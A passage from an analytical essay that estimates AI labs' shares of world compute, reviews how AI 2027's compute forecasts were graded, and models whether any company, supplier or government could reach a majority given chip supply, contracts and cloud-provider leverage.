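The evidence for 2026 has the same pattern. A panel in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 6 GW, and outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW by December. But 6 GW would run about 8 million H100e at Dean's efficiency figure for that year, while OpenAI would probably get no more than 6.6 million from the same power.

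OpenAI is also spending more than Dean forecast. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, compared with $40 billion in one of Dean's tables and $30 billion in another. But if it reaches 5.5 GW, its average compute over the year will be about 3.4 million H100e, below the 4 million Dean expected. Each H100e would then cost roughly $14,500 a year instead of $7,500 to $10,000. Dean expected much of the leader's growth to come from falling prices, and this part of the forecast is proving too optimistic.

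The leader's share would fall short of the forecast if the rest of the world kept building faster than Dean expected. Dean puts AI data-centre spending at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, whereas in May Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The two may define spending differently, but the gap is large. Existing contracts are also an obstacle, because cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers for years ahead. A laboratory that wants a bigger share may have to buy those customers out.

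Revenue is the best reason to expect a higher share. Dean expected the leader's annualised revenue to reach $50 billion at the end of 2026, and Anthropic's was reportedly near $45 billion by May. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the leader's share will be higher than projected for OpenAI alone.

### The forecasters' own grading

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) scores the scenario's numerical predictions by pace, where 50% means that progress is half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%, but growth in compute was "mostly on pace".

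The largest training run was the possible exception. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the forecast, the leader was by then finishing Agent-1, with four times the training compute of Agent-0. The group stressed that its guess was extremely uncertain because companies no longer disclose training compute.

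OpenAI's division of its compute makes the doubt more plausible. The company had a third less compute for research and training than Dean expected, so a run on Agent-1's scale would have taken up most of that compute for months. Laboratories may also have gained more from many experiments and smaller runs than from one very large run. A company's total compute is therefore a poor guide to the size of its biggest model.

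The overall score also depends on how much weight compute gets. Compute accounts for 7 of the 15 numerical predictions, so it weighs heavily in a simple average over predictions, which gives a pace of 75% (the median is 84%). The group prefers to average by category, which gives 58 to 66%, because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress than other measures.

In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. The update left out the compute predictions for late 2025, so the increase is not evidence that compute sped up. It also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had been well behind schedule, so part of the increase may come from the change in what the group counted. The group didn't grade the compute of DeepCent, the scenario's Chinese developer, because it had too little data. It still thought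 12% was a reasonable figure for China as a whole, but said it had no good sense of the true number.

### Compute and capabilities

The February grading is the clearest evidence that compute can be on schedule while capabilities are behind. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The group also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research much less than in the scenario.

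Part of the shortfall in that last result comes from a wrong starting point rather than from slow progress since. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it had published the scenario before a trial by the research organisation METR found that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of the graders made the same point and added that revenue was further ahead of the predictions than at the time of the grading.

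The gap between companies is a more direct test of what the leader's share of compute can predict. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about the share that Dean forecast for the leader, but it did not have OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. The AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

An older forecast went wrong in a similar way. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model used trends in computing to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy. But Cotra assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year to what a given amount of compute could achieve, and the actual figure was about 200%. That error, with a few smaller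 ones in the same direction, made AI seem further away than it was.

The AI Futures Project likewise attributes most of its uncertainty about timing to how capable a model will be for a given amount of compute. The simplest method in its summer update doesn't use compute as an input. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean AI could replace them. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. An error of two months in the doubling time would move that date by more than eight months, even if every company's share of the world's chips exactly matched Dean's forecast.

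## Whether any firm has approached a majority

No company came close to owning or using a majority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter of all the compute sold. The largest user had between a tenth and a seventh of the compute in operation, depending on how long chips take to install. The errors in these estimates are much too small to change this conclusion. At the top of Epoch AI's intervals, Google would own 5.9 million of 20 million H100e, or 29%, and DeepMind would use 2.55 million of 16 million, or 16%.

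No single owner had a majority, though Google, Microsoft and Meta together held roughly 52 to 57% of the compute sold. The five frontier labs together used about 38% of working compute, so even a merger of all five would have fallen short of a majority.

Google may have had a larger share before 2023, but the public data is too incomplete to confirm it. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, and its ownership data is generally less complete for earlier years. Even a majority is conceivable, because Google was using TPUs years before ChatGPT set off the rush for Nvidia's chips. But the world total was much smaller then. Dean estimates that all the AI chips from before 2023 amounted to about 2 million H100e, a tenth of what companies had bought by the end of 2025.

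### Time to a majority at a steady rate

A company's share rises only if its compute grows faster than the world's. Let *s* be its present share and *r* its yearly growth factor divided by the world's. After *t* years its share is *s* × *r*ᵗ, which reaches one half when

*t* = ln(0.5 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln *r*.

OpenAI had 10.9% of working compute at the end of 2025. If it quadruples its compute every year while the world's triples, *r* is 4/3 and

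*t* = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.109) ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 5.3 years,

which is the spring of 2031. The table gives the answer for other starting points and growth rates.

| Company and measure | Share at the end of 2025 | *r* | Years to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, share of working compute | 10.9% | 1.33 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI, with the growth in share that Dean forecasts | 10.9% | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, share of sold compute | 8.7% | 1.33 | 6.1 |
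| OpenAI, compute estimated from its cloud bills | 8.2% | 1.08 | over 20 |
| Google, share owned | 25% | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Google, if it had a million H100e fewer in 2025 | 21% | 1.03 | over 25 |

The starting share matters much less than the growth ratio. Halving the share adds 2.4 years when *r* is 4/3, but lowering *r* from 1.33 to 1.15 doubles the wait. The ratio is also the least certain number, since it comes from a year or two of estimates. The difference between the two rows for Google moves the date from 2029 to the 2050s, yet it is no larger than Epoch AI's last big revision of its TPU figures.

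Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic together, in what it calls a naïve illustration. The pair starts with 20% of the world's compute and grows 33% faster than the world does. Its share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five:

20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%.

On these assumptions, the pair would pass half of the world's AI compute after 3.2 years and use all of it after 5.6. Four or five labs growing at this rate would reach 100% sooner. The five frontier labs' combined share would rise from 38% to 100% in a little over three years.

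### Why the growth ratio would have to fall

The formula treats the leader and the world as if they were separate, but the leader's chips are part of the world total. As its share grows, a fixed growth rate for the world leaves less and less for everyone else. If the leader's compute grows fourfold and the world's threefold, everyone else's grows by a factor of

(3 − 4*s*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Leader's share at the start of the year | Growth of everyone else's compute | Leader's part of the year's new chips |
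|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.9× | 16% |
| 25% | 2.7× | 38% |
| 50% | 2× | 75% |
| 67% | 1× (no growth) | 100% |
| 75% | 0 (nothing left) | more than all of them |

If the leader held 11% of world AI compute, its growth would hardly affect other users. At 50%, it would need three quarters of the year's new chips to keep growing at the same pace, and at two thirds it would need all of them. Beyond that, it would also have to take over chips that others were already using. The last part of Epoch AI's illustration, from about half to 80%, is therefore much less plausible than the first.

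We get a more sensible path by holding constant the ratio between the leader's growth and everyone else's. For OpenAI that ratio starts at 4 ÷ 2.88 = 1.39. OpenAI had 10.9 ÷ 89.1 = 0.122 times as much compute as everyone else combined, and a majority means drawing level with them, which takes

ln(1 ÷ 0.122) ÷ ln 1.39 ≈ 6.4 years.

That is about a year longer than the simple formula gives. On this basis, Epoch AI's pair would have 62% after five years rather than 84%. Even this version assumes that one company can outgrow all the others at the same rate into the 2030s.

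OpenAI did not plan to approach a majority of world AI compute. It told investors in a memo, described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, that it expected to grow from low double-digit gigawatts in 2027 to about 30 GW in 2030. Starting from 12 GW, its capacity would grow about 1.36-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The forecast in *Europe 2031* implies that the world's AI data centres will draw roughly 300 GW by the end of 2030, so OpenAI would have about a tenth of the total, much as it does now. The memo dates from April 2026 and OpenAI has signed more contracts since, so 30 GW may be too low, but a majority would require about 150 GW, five times as much.

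### Reaching half quickly

If the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025 tripled in a year, half of the new total would be 24 million. OpenAI had 1.74 million, so to reach a majority in that year it would need

(24 − 1.74) ÷ 32 ≈ 70%

of all the new chips. This is more than Nvidia's entire part of the market. At the $1.60 an hour that OpenAI seems to have been paying, renting the extra 22 million H100e would cost about $310 billion a year, six times what the company planned to spend on compute in 2026. The chips would also need around 18 GW of power, and OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025.

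Spreading the climb over two years lowers the required share of new chips to 55%, and that share never falls below half, however long the climb takes. A company heading for a majority of the world's AI compute must therefore acquire more than half of the industry's new chips at some point. That would be visible well before the company held 50% of the total stock.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, recorded in the summer of 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are together taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% in 2027. If the trend continues, he thinks the two companies together will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He expects the world to add about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028.

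These figures can be turned into shares. Suppose that the chips added in 2026 give 1,210 H100e per megawatt, as Blackwell does, and that each later year's chips are 23% better. The world would then add about 36 million, 74 million and 128 million H100e to the 20 million it had bought by the end of 2025. With 30% of the first year's additions and 45% of the second's, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 47 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 36% of the total. To hold half of the 259 million a year later, they would need

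(129 − 47) ÷ 128 ≈ 64%

of everything added in 2028. So the forecast depends on another large jump in their part of new supply, beyond anything Patel says they have already signed for. And if the two split the compute evenly, each would have a quarter of the world's total, about what Google owns today.

Patel expects the jump because the two companies earn far more from a chip than other users do. He puts the cost of compute at $10 to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company with that margin can outbid almost anyone. If he is right, we would expect more decisions like SpaceX's to rent chips to Anthropic instead of keeping them for its own laboratory.

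He also sees how it could fail. Anyone can make money at current prices by serving a freely available model, so other users would not give up their chips cheaply. To reach 100 GW between them by the end of 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt a year, or $2.5 to $5 trillion a year in total. AI industry revenue was running at $345 billion a year in October 2026, according to figures from the newsletter Exponential View quoted by Understanding AI. The two companies' advantage would also shrink if regulation or their own safety concerns kept them from releasing their best models, because their revenue per megawatt would stall while competitors caught up.

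### Obstacles to buying a majority

Even the largest companies are finding it harder to get money. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion.

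Epoch AI estimates that once the top laboratories use most of the world's compute, increasing their compute fourfold a year would require AI investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's current annual economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

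The hyperscalers' spending also makes a majority less likely because Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have AI divisions that want chips. Patel doubts that they would rent out as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic would need. But a hyperscaler that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may prefer a tenant's guaranteed payments to a research project of its own that may not pay off.

Building data centres also takes time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the typical time from approval to running chips in the United States at 24 months. It calculates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Companies already have a strong incentive to build quickly, so a leader that suddenly wanted half the world's compute could not get it much faster by paying more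 for construction and would have to take capacity planned for others.

Much of that capacity is under contract. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and about 80% of that was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the chips, according to Reuters figures quoted in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Commitments like these make it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to take each other's chips. This barrier can fail in a downturn, because a laboratory that owes money for chips it can't use has a strong incentive to sublet them, and a richer competitor would be the obvious customer.

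The supply of chips is the slowest of these constraints to change. The most advanced factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose mirrors come from Carl Zeiss, and Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of them in 2030. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), objected that $6 billion of factory investment could support over $1 trillion of AI revenue within five years, so investment should rise sharply. Dylan Patel agreed that production would expand, but he didn't expect a crash programme in the next few years, because each supplier in the chain is slow to believe that the demand will last. A shortage could make a majority more or less likely, because it makes rapid growth harder for the leader but also raises prices, which the richest buyers can best afford.

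### Leases, mergers and governments

A company could also gain share by taking over existing compute. Anthropic did this by leasing Colossus 1, which added about 280,000 H100e. OpenAI would have needed more than twenty deals of that size to get from 1.74 million H100e to half of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025. Few other users have that much compute in one place, and most do not want to leave the business.

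If the two largest users, OpenAI and DeepMind, had merged, the combined company would have had 21% of working compute. Google could have reached the same share without a merger by giving DeepMind every working chip it owned, but it would have had to give up its cloud business and advertising systems. A merged Google and Microsoft would have owned 40 to 45% of sold compute. A cloud company that bought one of its tenants would increase its share of ownership very little, because it already owns many of the chips the tenant uses.

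Only a government could realistically assemble a majority in a short time. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so the country has legal authority over more than half of the total. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share rises from a fifth to a half through government action of this kind. Combining compute this way would take an extraordinary political decision, but it is the only way for one developer to reach a majority without running into the limits on chips and construction, since the chips would already be running.

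### Majorities among the suppliers

Nvidia designed about 65% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. It is the only company with a majority at any stage that the sales data measures directly, but it has little control over who uses its chips, or for what, after it sells them.

Nvidia can influence who gets new chips. About two thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, so the way Nvidia allocates scarce chips can quickly change buyers' shares. It could slow down a particular laboratory by supplying that laboratory's cloud provider last. It could not give any laboratory half the world's compute within a year, because that would take 70% of new chips, which is more than Nvidia's entire output.

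Large customers can also use chips other than Nvidia's, as Google has done with TPUs and Amazon with Trainium. Switching chip designers is expensive because so much software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which had four million developers in 2023. But at least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, has accepted that expense and runs its models on chips from four designers.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. Understanding AI reports that the most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes the processors in Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, which alone account for more than half of the world's AI compute. Competing designers, such as Nvidia and AMD, depend on the same factories.

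TSMC makes chips that its customers design, which gives it no AI models or data centres of its own. It could ration production, and a war or an earthquake could stop it. A long stoppage would leave developers' shares roughly unchanged, because nobody could add many chips. Companies that already owned many chips, Google above all, would be in a much stronger position than laboratories counting on next year's deliveries.

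### Control over rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic use far more compute than they own, which gives the cloud companies some power over them. The most detailed official account of that power is a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). For the report, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their agreements. By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in it.

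Staff found that the investments required the laboratories to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services. The laboratories got discounted computing in return, but the cloud companies received significant equity and a share of the revenue. To varying degrees, the cloud companies also gained consultation rights, some control, and exclusive or preferential treatment. They could see confidential information about a laboratory's models, finances and customers, and staff warned that they might use it to develop competing products.

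Such terms make it harder for a laboratory to leave its provider. A contract may require it to stay, and its engineers may have adapted their software to that provider's chips. Staff also raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit supply to developers other than its partner. Such limits could matter a great deal, because one of the cloud companies told the FTC that the quality of AI results depended mostly on the amount of computing used in training.

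The staff findings describe risks and are not a ruling that anyone broke the law. They also rest on company documents from before October 2024. Since then, OpenAI has also signed with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic with Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Having more suppliers reduces each one's leverage over the laboratories, but the conflict of interest remains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

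A landlord's control depends mainly on how soon it can take the chips back. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end the original Colossus agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Particle News' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*. SpaceX could therefore take back compute equal to about a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and give it to its own laboratory. Under a long contract without such a clause, the landlord has to wait until the contract is up for renewal.

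Ownership can be divided too. Epoch AI notes that outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centres, and that a technology company may use a data centre as collateral. If the company defaulted, its lenders would have a say in who used the chips.

No cloud company is known to come closer to majority control of a frontier lab's compute than Amazon does with Anthropic. The two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic held 42 to 59% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Using that position against Anthropic would have badly hurt Amazon, which was a major investor in the lab and relied on it as the main outside customer for Trainium chips.
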